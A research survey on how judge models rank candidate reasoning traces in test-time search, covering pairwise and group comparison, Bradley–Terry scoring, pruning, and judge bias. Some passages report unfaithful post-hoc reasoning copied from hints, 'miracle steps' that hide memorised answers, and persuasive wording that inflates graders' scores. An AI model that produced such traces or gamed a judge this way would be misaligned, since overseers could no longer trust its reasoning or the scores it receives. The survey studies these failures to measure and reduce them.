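# Ranking feedback from a judge model in the search for faithful, well-justified reasoning

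## What is searched, what the judge sees, and what counts as good reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On problems in mathematics, logic or programming, it often does better when it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) reviews results from complexity theory on the limits of what a model can compute in a single pass through its layers, where the depth of computation is the same however hard the problem is. Writing steps down gets around this limit because the model can record a partial result, use it in later steps, and continue for as many steps as the problem needs.

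The model draws each step from a probability distribution, so a second attempt at the same problem can go differently from the first. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives the standard notation. For a problem x and a trace y made of steps y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the problem and on the steps before it:

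P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that relying on a single trace is weak because one unlucky draw early on affects everything after it, and the trace has little chance to recover. The obvious remedy is to sample several traces and choose among them.

Some ways of choosing among candidates need no judge. Self-consistency, for example, samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N gives every candidate a score v and returns the one with the highest, which *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) writes as y* = arg max v(y) over the N samples. When no calculator or test suite can supply v, a model has to. That model is called the judge, and the model that writes the candidates is called the policy. The same network can serve as both.

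Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidate solutions is correct. It generally rises with N, as *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. But the correct candidate still has to be selected, and choosing at random is no more accurate on average than generating a single solution. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) lists this "selection problem" as one of two bottlenecks of sampling many solutions, along with the time it takes to generate them.

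### The loop

The simplest design is to choose once, after all the candidates have been generated. More ambitious systems generate candidates, judge them, continue from the most promising ones, and repeat. Continuing can mean revising a solution, extending an unfinished one, or going back to an earlier step and sampling again. In this report, "search" means this repeated process, and "ranking feedback" means the ordering of candidates that guides it.

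*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale search in which one network both writes and judges mathematical proofs. For each problem, the system starts with 64 candidate proofs and writes 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 in total. Each critique ends with a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatal flaw. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its critiques, preferring those that report a fault. It writes one revised proof from each pair, so a round yields 512 new candidates. The process stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the top-scoring proofs. They judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad solved, and gave 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an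 undergraduate competition.

The same kind of score can also be used to train the policy. Wei and colleagues stress the difference between the two uses because the literature calls both scores "reward". In search, a score affects how one problem is handled and leaves the model unchanged, so a judge's mistake spoils only one answer. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model's parameters and so affects every later problem, which means the model may keep repeating an error that the judge rewarded.

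### What the judge has to go on

A judge normally receives the problem and the candidate's text, perhaps with a list of marking criteria. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* defines the ideal judge as an estimate of the probability that a trace is correct, given only the problem and the trace's text.

The judge normally has no reference answer. If it had one, a simple comparison could do much of the grading, as it does in training on problems with known answers. But an open problem has no answer key, and a proof has no final number to compare. Shao and colleagues were encouraged that people can find faults in a proof without seeing a reference solution, and they trained their judge to do the same.

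The judge also cannot see the policy's internal computation, the numerical activity inside the network while it produced the text. Nwadike and colleagues point out that developers of many frontier systems do not share weights or activations with outsiders. People who do have access find them hard to interpret. So the judge works from the written trace and cannot assess any computation that left no sign there.

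Judges come in three main kinds. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution and is trained on labels that record whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each step. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that reads instructions and one or more candidates, then writes a verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists verdict formats that include a score on a scale, a yes or no, and a preference between two candidates.

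Step scores can measure different things. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* treats each one as the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, and multiplies them. Three steps at 0.9 each then give a trace a score of about 0.73, and the score falls quickly as traces get longer. But many process reward models estimate how likely the reasoning is to reach the right answer, not whether it is sound so far. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that human labels of step correctness are expensive, so developers often have the policy finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. They cite work suggesting that soundness and likely success may be largely independent. A bad step that happens to lead to the right answer would score well under this method, even though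 a human label would mark it as wrong.

### Four properties that are easy to run together

A trace is correct if its final answer is right. It is well-justified if its written steps follow from the premises and together support the answer. It is faithful if the text reflects what led the model to that answer. It is plausible if it looks right to a reader, whether or not it is right.

Models often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a finding from ProcessBench, a benchmark of annotated solutions, that 51.8% of correct answers on a set of olympiad-level problems had invalid reasoning behind them. Grading hard mathematics by the final answer alone therefore lets through many solutions with invalid reasoning.

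The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations predates chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discussed explanations of model predictions in general. They argued that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. They worried that a court shown a model's prediction of reoffending, with a convincing account of how the model reached it, would believe the account. Their argument was about human readers, but it seems to apply to a judge model that reads the same text, unless the judge has information about the policy that people lack. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought strict faithfulness was an unrealistic standard and wanted researchers to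 measure faithfulness by degrees.

Faithfulness and justification are also separate. Nwadike and colleagues, who call well-justified traces "valid", note that a trace may accurately report what the model relied on, and so be faithful, even when the reasoning is wrong.

Many papers use "faithful" to mean what this report calls well-justified. Lee and Hockenmaier found that the most common definition of faithfulness is logical consistency between a text and the query or the preceding steps, with no reference to what happened inside the model. For example, "intra-chain faithfulness" in *FACT-E* (2026) concerns the logical dependencies between steps and whether their content is right. Other papers combine the two senses. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model as faithful on a problem only if its output is internally consistent and its stated reasoning has a causal effect on what follows. The quickest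 way to tell which sense a paper uses is to look at its test. If the test consists of reading the chain, the paper is about justification or plausibility. If the researchers change something and check whether the answer changes with it, the paper is probably about faithfulness as defined here.

### One problem, five traces

A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns over the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?

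Trace A calculates that the outward leg takes two hours and the return leg one, so the car covers 120 km in 3 hours and averages 40 km/h.

Trace B averages the two speeds, (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h, on the grounds that the two legs are equally long. The reasoning reads smoothly but is wrong. The car spends twice as long at the lower speed, so that speed should count for twice as much.

Trace C takes a third off the faster speed, 60 − 20, and gets 40 with no reason given.

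Trace D's text is identical to trace A's, but D's prompt contained a hint that the answer was 40, and the model took the number from that hint.

Trace E is A in other words: two hours there, one hour back, 120 km in all, hence 40 km/h.

| Trace | Correct | Well-justified | Faithful | Plausible | What the text alone can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | a sound derivation |
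| B | no | no | yes | yes | a false step, if the judge checks it |
| C | yes | no | unknown | to a hasty reader | a missing reason |
| D | yes | yes | no | yes | the same as A |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes | the same content as A |

The entries under "faithful" for A, B and E are stipulated. The column is meant to show that nothing in those texts could establish them.

B is the ordinary case for a judge. The error is visible in the written reasoning, and a judge that recomputes the average from distance and time will catch it. But the remark about equal distances sounds like a reason, so a judge that goes by tone may miss the error.

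C is harder to judge because its answer is right. For equal distances at speeds a and b, the average is 2ab / (a + b). When b is twice a, this equals two thirds of b, so the rule in C works for this problem by luck. If the outward speed were 20 km/h, the true average would be 30, but the rule would still give 40. An outcome reward model is trained on labels that would mark C as a success. The same is true of a process reward model whose labels come from finishing the solution many times, since nearly every continuation of C's one step ends at 40. To mark C down, a judge has to detect that C gives no reason for its rule.

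Real models produce traces like C. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions in which a small model, trained only on final answers, reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. They sorted 131 instances into six types. Twenty-two were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another 21 were "miracle steps", where the correct expression appears without derivation after confused working. The researchers then had the model give answers with no reasoning at all. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect that the model had memorised some of these answers in its original training. The table has "unknown" for C because the model may have applied its odd rule, or it may already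 have had 40 and written something down to reach it.

A judge that reads only text, however good, has no basis for scoring D differently from A, because the two are the same string of characters. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the more general point that a chain whose steps all agree may be either real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact. Showing the judge the whole prompt, including the hint, would help a little. It would reveal that a shortcut was available, but not whether the model took it, and an innocent trace written under the same prompt would look just as suspicious. Finding out requires running the policy again, say with a hint of 45 or with one of the written steps altered, and checking whether the answer changes.

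Trace D has the right answer and a good argument, so it is as useful as Trace A to someone who only wants the problem solved. The difference matters to anyone who reads the trace to predict what the model will do next time, because the same model might well produce Trace B if given a hint of 45.

E's only fault is that generating it uses computation to repeat A's argument. A second sample that agrees with the first does carry some information, and *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* treats clusters of matching answers or similar traces as evidence that a candidate is right. But once the judge has checked the argument in A, a different derivation of 40 would give it something new to check, while a paraphrase of A does not. Generating candidates like E is therefore redundant exploration, and a judge that scores candidates one at a time cannot detect it, because E is redundant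 only in comparison with A.

The aim under examination is a system that ranks A above B and C, detects D, and spends nothing on E.

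## How a judge's comparisons become a ranking

A judge that reads traces A and B together can detect that one ends at 40 km/h and the other at 45, so at least one must be wrong. If it reads only B, it has no conflicting answer to compare, and may well give B nine out of ten for a smooth argument with a reason attached. The number of candidates a judge reads at once therefore affects which errors it catches, as well as how much compute the ranking takes.

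In pointwise judging, the judge reads one candidate per call and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. In pairwise judging, it reads two and either names the better one or rates both. In groupwise judging, it reads several and rates each of them. Pointwise judging of 128 candidates takes 128 calls. Comparing every pair would take 8,128 calls, since N candidates form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Practical pairwise systems therefore compare only some pairs and infer the rest of the order. Groups of four cover all 128 candidates in 32 calls, though each call is longer.

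### Why isolated scores lack a common scale

Scores from two separate calls are comparable only if the judge used the scale the same way both times, and pointwise scoring doesn't ensure that. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *V1* using statistical models of choice. Preferences between candidates show how they rank in quality, but any rescaling that keeps the order would fit the same preferences, so a rating of 8 has no fixed meaning.

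This argument is weaker for problems with right answers, because the probability that a solution is correct is a meaningful scale, and a well-calibrated judge could apply it to one candidate at a time. A better argument against pointwise scoring is that current judges don't use the scale that way. Singh and colleagues describe a problem from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming tasks, on which 4 of 16 candidate programs were correct. Scoring them one at a time, the judge gave 12 programs the maximum of 10, and the one it selected was too slow on large inputs. Comparing programs in pairs revealed the difference between their algorithms and led to a correct choice. On another problem, the only correct program scored 8 and a wrong one scored 10.

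*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) shows how both kinds of judging treat one wrong solution. The problem, from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), asks for the smallest value of xyz for positive numbers x, y and z that satisfy three equations. The answer is 1/576. Many candidate solutions relied on the assumption that all three numbers were greater than 1, which leads to 576. Of 128 candidates, 45 had the right answer and 67 had 576, so choosing the most common answer would have given the wrong result.

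The judge rated one of these wrong solutions by itself 20 times and gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of those ratings. It then rated the same solution 20 times in random groups of four and gave it 1 or 2 in 17 of them. In one group, three solutions ended at 576 and one ended at 1/576. The judge compared the two answers, then checked whether the question allowed numbers below 1, and rated the three wrong solutions 1. Buvanesh and colleagues chose this case to illustrate how comparison can help, so it doesn't show how often comparison helps.

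### A test on 500 pairs of programs

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, measured the difference on a larger sample of 500 pairs of programs. The programs came from about 60 problems used to train competitors for a national informatics olympiad, and in each pair one program passed the hidden tests and the other failed. When the model judged programs one at a time, it was right about both members of a pair 59.2% of the time. It picked the passing program 86.2% of the time when it saw the two together and had to say which was more likely to pass.

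The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 59.2% for pointwise judging counts ties as failures. Pointwise judging was right about 96.4% of the programs that passed but only 62.2% of those that failed. Together, these three percentages imply that the judge approved both programs in about 37% of pairs, rejected both in 3%, and got the two the wrong way round in less than 1%, so nearly all its failures were ties. If a coin toss settled the ties, the better program would win about 79% of the time, and the advantage of pairwise judging would be about 7 points instead of 27.

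The result also shows that the pointwise judge's problem was approving too many failing programs. It rarely preferred the failing program to the passing one, but it often approved both, so its verdicts could not separate them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A set of pairwise verdicts is not yet a ranking. Some candidates will have met stronger opponents than others, and some verdicts will conflict. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each candidate i a score s_i and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between their scores:

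P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Two candidates with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 gives the stronger candidate about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, so the scores only compare the candidates with one another. They don't show whether any candidate is correct, and one will rank first even if all 20 are wrong.

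Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Zhou and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. They also subtract a small penalty for large scores, ½λ Σ s_i² with λ = 0.01. The penalty fixes the overall level of the scores and keeps a candidate's score finite even if it won every comparison.

They prefer the Bradley–Terry model to a simple win rate because each candidate meets only a few opponents. Suppose two candidates each win two of four comparisons, one against the four strongest candidates in the pool and the other against the four weakest. Their win rates are equal, but the model gives the first a higher score because its opponents have higher scores.

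A single score per candidate cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles seem to be fairly rare. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) checked sets of three candidates in mathematics, general knowledge and chess, and found that 89–98% had a consistent order, depending on the judge and its instructions.

OpenDeepThink applies the Bradley–Terry model repeatedly during a search. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 programs, then uses 40 calls to compare each with four others chosen at random. The system fits the scores, keeps the top five programs unchanged and discards the bottom five. The model then rewrites the top 15 using the criticisms from the comparisons, and these rewrites join the five kept programs to make 20 again. After three rounds, the system compares each program with ten others and submits the one with the highest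 score. The full search takes about 285 calls.

On the 64 hardest of 192 programming problems, a single attempt succeeded 11% of the time. The top-ranked of the 20 original programs was correct on 23% of the problems, and the final choice on 50%. Much of that improvement came from the rewriting, so Zhou and colleagues ran two comparisons to isolate the effect of the ranking. In the first, the model judged each of the 20 original programs on its own 14 times. The selected program was correct on 26% of the problems, slightly better than the 23% from pairwise judging, but this took 280 judging calls instead of 40. In the second, the model revised its programs for six rounds without comparing them, then judged each one on its own eight times. The resulting pool was nearly as good as OpenDeepThink's, with 33% of programs correct against 36%, but the selected program was correct on only 41% of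 the problems, against OpenDeepThink's 50%. Better selection probably accounts for most of that nine-point difference.

The method did worse outside programming. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two rounds of rewriting. It rose by 5 points in mathematics but fell by 25 points on the eight questions in the humanities and social sciences. Zhou and colleagues think that repeated selection amplifies noise where the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The samples are too small to establish that, but a ranking is unlikely to be more reliable than the verdicts it is based on.

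### V1-Infer: choosing which candidates to compare

OpenDeepThink picks opponents at random. V1-Infer, the ranking procedure of Singh and colleagues, uses the results so far to decide which pair to compare next. The model that wrote the candidates reads two of them and rates each from 1 to 10. The one with the higher rating wins, and the gap between the ratings determines how much the result counts:

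w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ)

Here r_i and r_j are the two ratings, 9 is the largest possible gap, and τ is a small minimum weight that lets near-ties count for something. A candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

μ_i = Σ w_ij v_ij / Σ w_ij

where v_ij is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the sums run over the opponents it has met. Suppose a candidate beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7. The win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss 1/9 (if τ is no larger than that), so the score is about 0.86, compared with an unweighted win rate of 0.5. The formula treats a large gap as a sign of confidence. This helps if the judge is usually right when it is confident, but it also gives the most weight to confident mistakes.

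The comparisons come in two phases. In the coverage phase, every candidate starts with a score of 0.5, and the system pairs candidates at random so that each has at least one comparison. It then pairs those still below a set minimum number of comparisons with the opponents closest to them in current score. Without this phase, a good candidate could drop out of contention after one unlucky verdict.

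The system uses the rest of the budget in a phase modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments, where players with similar records meet. It sorts the candidates by score and pairs near neighbours, preferring those with close scores that have not yet been compared. It updates the scores after each round. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between near-equals is the most informative because its result is the hardest to predict. With 16 candidates, Singh and colleagues set the budget at 16, 32 or 48 of the 120 possible comparisons.

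In their fairest test, pointwise and pairwise judging used the same number of model calls, including the calls that generated the candidate solutions. With 64 calls per problem, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on programming benchmarks with pointwise judging and 45% with pairwise. The compute was not necessarily equal, though, because the judge reads two solutions in each pairwise call.

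Most of their other results compare the methods on the same 16 candidates without equalising the number of judging calls. The reported gains in these comparisons range from 4.3 to 10 points, and extra judging may explain some of them. The gains were largest on hard problems. On LiveCodeBench, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on hard problems rose from 40.2% with a single attempt to 63.9% with 48 comparisons, while its accuracy on easy problems was already 99.3%.

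Singh and colleagues also tried the method on 300 real software issues, with eight candidate patches for each. The judge saw only the description of the issue and the patches, and could not run any code. Pairwise judging fixed 33.3% of the issues, pointwise judging 28.3%, and taking the first patch 26.3%. (They also train a model to make such comparisons, which a later section takes up.)

### SCORPIO: random groups

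SCORPIO, the method of Buvanesh and colleagues, is simpler. It shuffles the candidates, splits them into groups of four, and has the judge rate all four in one call. Then it reshuffles for another round. A candidate's final score is the unweighted average of its ratings. With N candidates, groups of K and M rounds, this takes MN/K calls.

Buvanesh and colleagues tested SCORPIO on pools of 128 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, with each model judging its own candidates. They measured cost in dollars, which accounts for the longer calls. On HMMT problems and a set of logic puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2–7 points higher than that of the stronger of V1-Infer and pointwise scoring, and it matched that method's best accuracy at 17–41% lower cost. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached about the same accuracy.

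Larger groups make each round cheaper, so the same money buys more ratings per candidate, but they can also make the judge's task harder. On LiveCodeBench, groups of eight produced more systematic errors than smaller groups, so Buvanesh and colleagues chose groups of four.

They also used SCORPIO to guide a tree search. The policy pauses every 2,048 tokens, the judge rates groups of unfinished solutions by how likely each is to reach a correct answer, and the system drops the lowest quarter. This happens up to four times. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B reached an accuracy 10 points above the best alternative. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, SCORPIO only matched DeepConf, a method that needs no judge because it drops solutions when the policy's token probabilities suggest low confidence. The policy was already good at those problems, so a judge had less to add. In a separate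 test with 128 starting solutions, rating each unfinished solution three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2–6 points.

### What repetition can and cannot correct

A judge that samples its output can give different verdicts on the same pair. Take one right and one wrong solution to a problem, and let p be the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high as the right one. Buvanesh and colleagues split this chance of error into two parts:

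p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias. A perfect judge would have p = 0, so the bias is p. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the outcome changes between runs. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the judge always gives the same verdict, right or wrong.

Averaging the two terms separately over many pairs can distinguish judges that have the same overall error rate. For example, one judge might have a 30% chance of error on every pair, while another is always right on 70% of pairs and always wrong on the rest. Both have an average error of 0.3, but the average squared bias is 0.09 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Repeating the comparisons helps only with the first judge, because its errors are random.

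Suppose a judge compares the same pair five times, independently, and the majority decides. If each verdict is wrong with probability p = 0.3, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time, compared with about 84% if p = 0.7. With 21 votes, the figures are about 3% and 97%.

| Chance of error in one vote | Chance of error, majority of five | Squared bias, before → after | Variance, before → after |
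|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.14 |

Variance falls by the same amount in both rows, but at p = 0.7 the judge is becoming more consistently wrong. Someone who checked only whether the verdicts agreed would miss this difference.

The table also explains why the measured bias unexpectedly falls at first as the judge gives more ratings. Some right solutions have a higher average rating than their wrong rivals but sometimes lose because the ratings fluctuate. Averaging more ratings corrects these errors, which reduces squared bias as well as variance. The remaining bias comes from pairs where the wrong solution has the higher average rating, and more averaging makes the wrong solution win more often.

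To estimate bias and variance, Buvanesh and colleagues ran each ranking procedure 20 times and counted how often each wrong solution ranked above each right one. Between 10 and 20 rounds of SCORPIO, variance fell by 19–28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias accounted for 66–87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and benchmark. They then fitted a curve to the falling variance and estimated that bias's share would reach 91–99% as the number of rounds grew. The curve fitted the measurements closely, but the estimate is an extrapolation from 20 rounds.

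SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128 across the two models and three benchmarks. Biased ranking is probably the main reason. On the mathematics problems, though, pass@128 counts any candidate with the right final answer, including one like trace C that reaches it without a valid argument. A judge that correctly marked such a candidate down would lose accuracy on this measure. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from such cases.

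Larger models have this problem too. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, and its bias stopped falling while its variance kept falling.

### Where the bias comes from

The order in which a judge sees two candidates can affect its verdict, which is easy to test by swapping them. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using small Qwen 3 models and pairs of responses from a standard benchmark for judges. The 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict after the swap 83.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.3% when it reasoned first. Even with reasoning, order still changed the verdict for about one pair in eleven.

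The direction of the effect can vary even for one judge. Guan and Du found that GPT-5-mini chose the first solution 32–36% of the time when it compared solutions by GPT-5.2, but 68% of the time when it compared HMMT solutions by the much weaker Qwen3-8B. A fixed correction for order would be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues randomise the order instead. Guan and Du ask the judge twice, once in each order, and choose at random if the verdicts conflict. Both methods turn a systematic advantage for one candidate into random noise, which repetition can reduce.

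Length is harder to deal with, because a long solution is long in either position. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse response in each pair, the 4-billion-parameter judge's consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Both figures were lower than for any other bias they tested.

Buvanesh et al. and Singh et al. cite earlier evidence that models favour their own writing, or accept their own wrong solutions too readily. If one model wrote all the candidates, a general bias towards its own style should raise all their scores together and mostly cancel out when they are compared. Shared misconceptions are probably the greater danger. A model that wrongly assumes x, y and z must exceed 1 when it solves a problem may make the same assumption when it judges, and would then consistently rate the wrong solution higher.

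Using a different judge can help. Buvanesh and colleagues had other models judge solutions by Qwen3.5-4B. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ranking error on HMMT fell from 0.17 to 0.07, and the accuracy of the selected answer rose from 67.6% to 75.0%. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. But GPT-OSS-20B is also more capable, and a larger Qwen model also reduced bias, so the improvement does not prove that self-preference caused the ranking errors.

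Comparing Qwen3.5-4B with Gemma-4-E4B is more informative about the value of a different judge, because the two models had almost the same overall bias on LiveCodeBench. They still disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, with Qwen alone right on 6.2% of all pairs and Gemma alone on 7.7%. Since they make different mistakes, combining their verdicts might correct some errors that neither would correct by voting over its own repeated verdicts.

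Persuasive wording can also mislead a judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 judges and found that such wording could raise their scores for wrong mathematical solutions. Larger models were not much more resistant, and pairwise judging was susceptible too. Repeated calls are unlikely to remove this error, because the wording is the same each time.

### Random groups, tournaments and separate criteria

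The evidence on whether to match candidates at random or by score is mixed. On LiveCodeBench, Singh and colleagues got 76.3% with V1-Infer, which matches by score, and 72.5% with random pairing, a difference of five problems out of 131. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairing reduced variance faster. They used two candidates per call for both approaches, so group size could not explain the result. Candidates of similar quality are harder to compare, and the judge's verdicts on them change more from run to run.

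V1-Infer had lower bias than SCORPIO on LiveCodeBench, which could matter more at high budgets, when most of the variance has gone. But within the budgets that Buvanesh and colleagues tested, SCORPIO's total ranking error was similar or lower. Differences in pool size and scoring may explain the conflicting results. Singh and colleagues ranked 16 candidates, while Buvanesh and colleagues ranked 128. V1-Infer counts weighted wins, which depend heavily on the opponent's strength, whereas SCORPIO averages ratings. For a large pool, random groups seem the better default, since they are simpler and were at least as accurate in the direct comparison.

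Guan and Du changed what the judges are asked rather than how candidates are paired. In their method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, eight candidates enter a knockout, and five judges vote on each match, each with its own instructions about what to check. In one of their examples, the problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that the product of every two neighbours is at most 20, counting rotations as different. One solution fixed the position of the 7 and got 8 arrangements. The other allowed for the 7's seven possible positions and got 56, which is correct. Four judges preferred the correct solution, and the judge for unit conversions expressed no preference.

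In 14 of 15 combinations of policy and task, the method outperformed majority voting, a trained reward model, and a pointwise system in which the same five judges approved or rejected each candidate. For GPT-5.2 on AIME problems, it scored 82.7%, compared with 78.0% for the pointwise system.

Guan and Du then replaced the five specialised judges with one general judge that voted five times on which solution was better. The specialised judges did better in all ten settings tested. On the tasks with a right answer, five votes from the general judge beat one by only 0.7 to 3.2 points, as one would expect if many of its errors were systematic.

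More surprisingly, five general pairwise votes did worse than pointwise approval by the specialised judges in nine of the ten settings. On AIME, GPT-5.2 got 69.3% with the general votes and 78.0% with pointwise approval. So comparing candidates is not always better than judging each one alone, and what the judge has to check can matter more than how many candidates it sees. The specialised judges' advantage may come partly from checking in different ways, not only from checking different aspects, since two of the five mathematics judges assess general correctness, one by summarising the solution and the other by looking for mistakes.

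Written criteria also let a user change what the ranking rewards. When Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and gave it triple weight, the selected AIME solutions became 13–16% shorter, with little loss of accuracy. A developer could likewise give extra weight to logical soundness. Guan and Du included a judge for logical soundness in their general-knowledge and chess tasks, but they scored only the final answer or move, so their experiments do not show whether the selected reasoning was better justified.

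The tournament is more accurate, but it can use about four times as many input tokens as pointwise approval because each comparison includes two solutions and runs in both orders. Its benefit also depends on the candidate pool. With 16 candidates per problem, the tournament passed over a correct solution by GPT-5.2 on 12.7% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions but on only 1.1% of the HMMT problems. On 57% of the HMMT problems, none of the 16 candidates was correct, so a better ranking could not have helped.

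## How a ranking decides which reasoning is continued

A search system can use a judge's ranking to pick one answer from a set of finished solutions, to drop weak unfinished ones, or to decide which solution the policy should revise next. A wrong verdict does more harm in some of these uses than in others. If the judge ranks a wrong finished solution first, the right one is still in the pool, and another round of judging might find it. If the system drops the only promising unfinished solution, it can't recover it later in the search. A wrong verdict about what to revise wastes a revision, but the system usually keeps the other solutions and can return to them.

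Choosing among finished solutions, also called re-ranking, is the simplest of these uses and usually takes the least compute. Pruning and guided revision are worth the extra compute only if they give better results than re-ranking.

### Pruning unfinished solutions

Beam search prunes partial solutions at regular intervals. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a version that prunes after every step. The policy writes K candidate first steps. The judge scores them, the system keeps the best b, and the policy writes K/b continuations of each, giving K candidates again. The cycle repeats until all b surviving solutions are complete. With K = 64 and b = 8, the system discards 56 partial solutions at every step.

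Ranking partial solutions lets the policy stop working on those that have already gone wrong. In the average-speed problem, a solution that begins by averaging 30 and 60 is very unlikely to end at 40, and if the judge ranks it low after one line, the policy doesn't have to generate the rest. But the judge may also drop every valid partial solution, which Yu and colleagues define as one that can still lead to the right answer. Validity in this sense is weaker than soundness, since trace C's unexplained rule would qualify.

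Pruning errors compound across stages. If the system has a 95% chance of keeping at least one valid path at each of ten independent stages, the chance that a valid path survives all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 90% per stage, it is about 35%. To keep a valid path 90% of the time over ten stages, the system would need to succeed about 99% of the time at each one.

In practice, a judge's errors at different stages are probably not independent. If the judge failed on the same 5% of problems at every stage and never on the others, a valid path would survive on 95% of problems however many stages there were. Most judges presumably fall between this case and full independence.

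A large set of candidates also makes the judge's task harder. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) treats a score as partly merit and partly error. A system that always takes the highest score will tend to choose a candidate whose error raises its score, and large errors of this kind become more likely as the number of candidates grows.

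Suppose one of 64 partial solutions is valid, and each of the other 63 has a 2% chance of outscoring it. If those chances are independent, a system that keeps only the top candidate will keep the valid one 28% of the time. A system that keeps the top eight will lose it only if at least eight others outscore it, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10,000.

A wider beam would therefore almost solve the problem if the judge's errors were unrelated, but wrong solutions to the same problem often share a mistake. If most of the 63 rest on an assumption that the judge also makes, as in the HMMT problem, they may all outscore the valid one. The paper's mathematical bound similarly implies that a wider beam reduces the effect of favourable errors but does not remove it, and that the errors still accumulate with depth.

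### When more search does worse than sampling

Yu and colleagues tested beam search with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems at five difficulty levels from MATH. They trained two judges for each model. The outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer, and the process reward model predicts whether the solution's steps are correct.

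They compared the coverage of beam search with that of repeated sampling, in which the policy writes complete solutions without a judge. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, but beam search had the advantage of more compute because it generates eight candidates per surviving path at every step.

With a single finished solution, search was well ahead of repeated sampling, and on GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions, repeated sampling had overtaken it on GSM8K, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, search guided by the value model fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

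Search's early lead is partly due to its greater use of compute. A search that returns one solution has chosen among eight candidates at each step, while a single sampled solution is one attempt without any such selection. The later reversal is more informative because search did worse despite this advantage.

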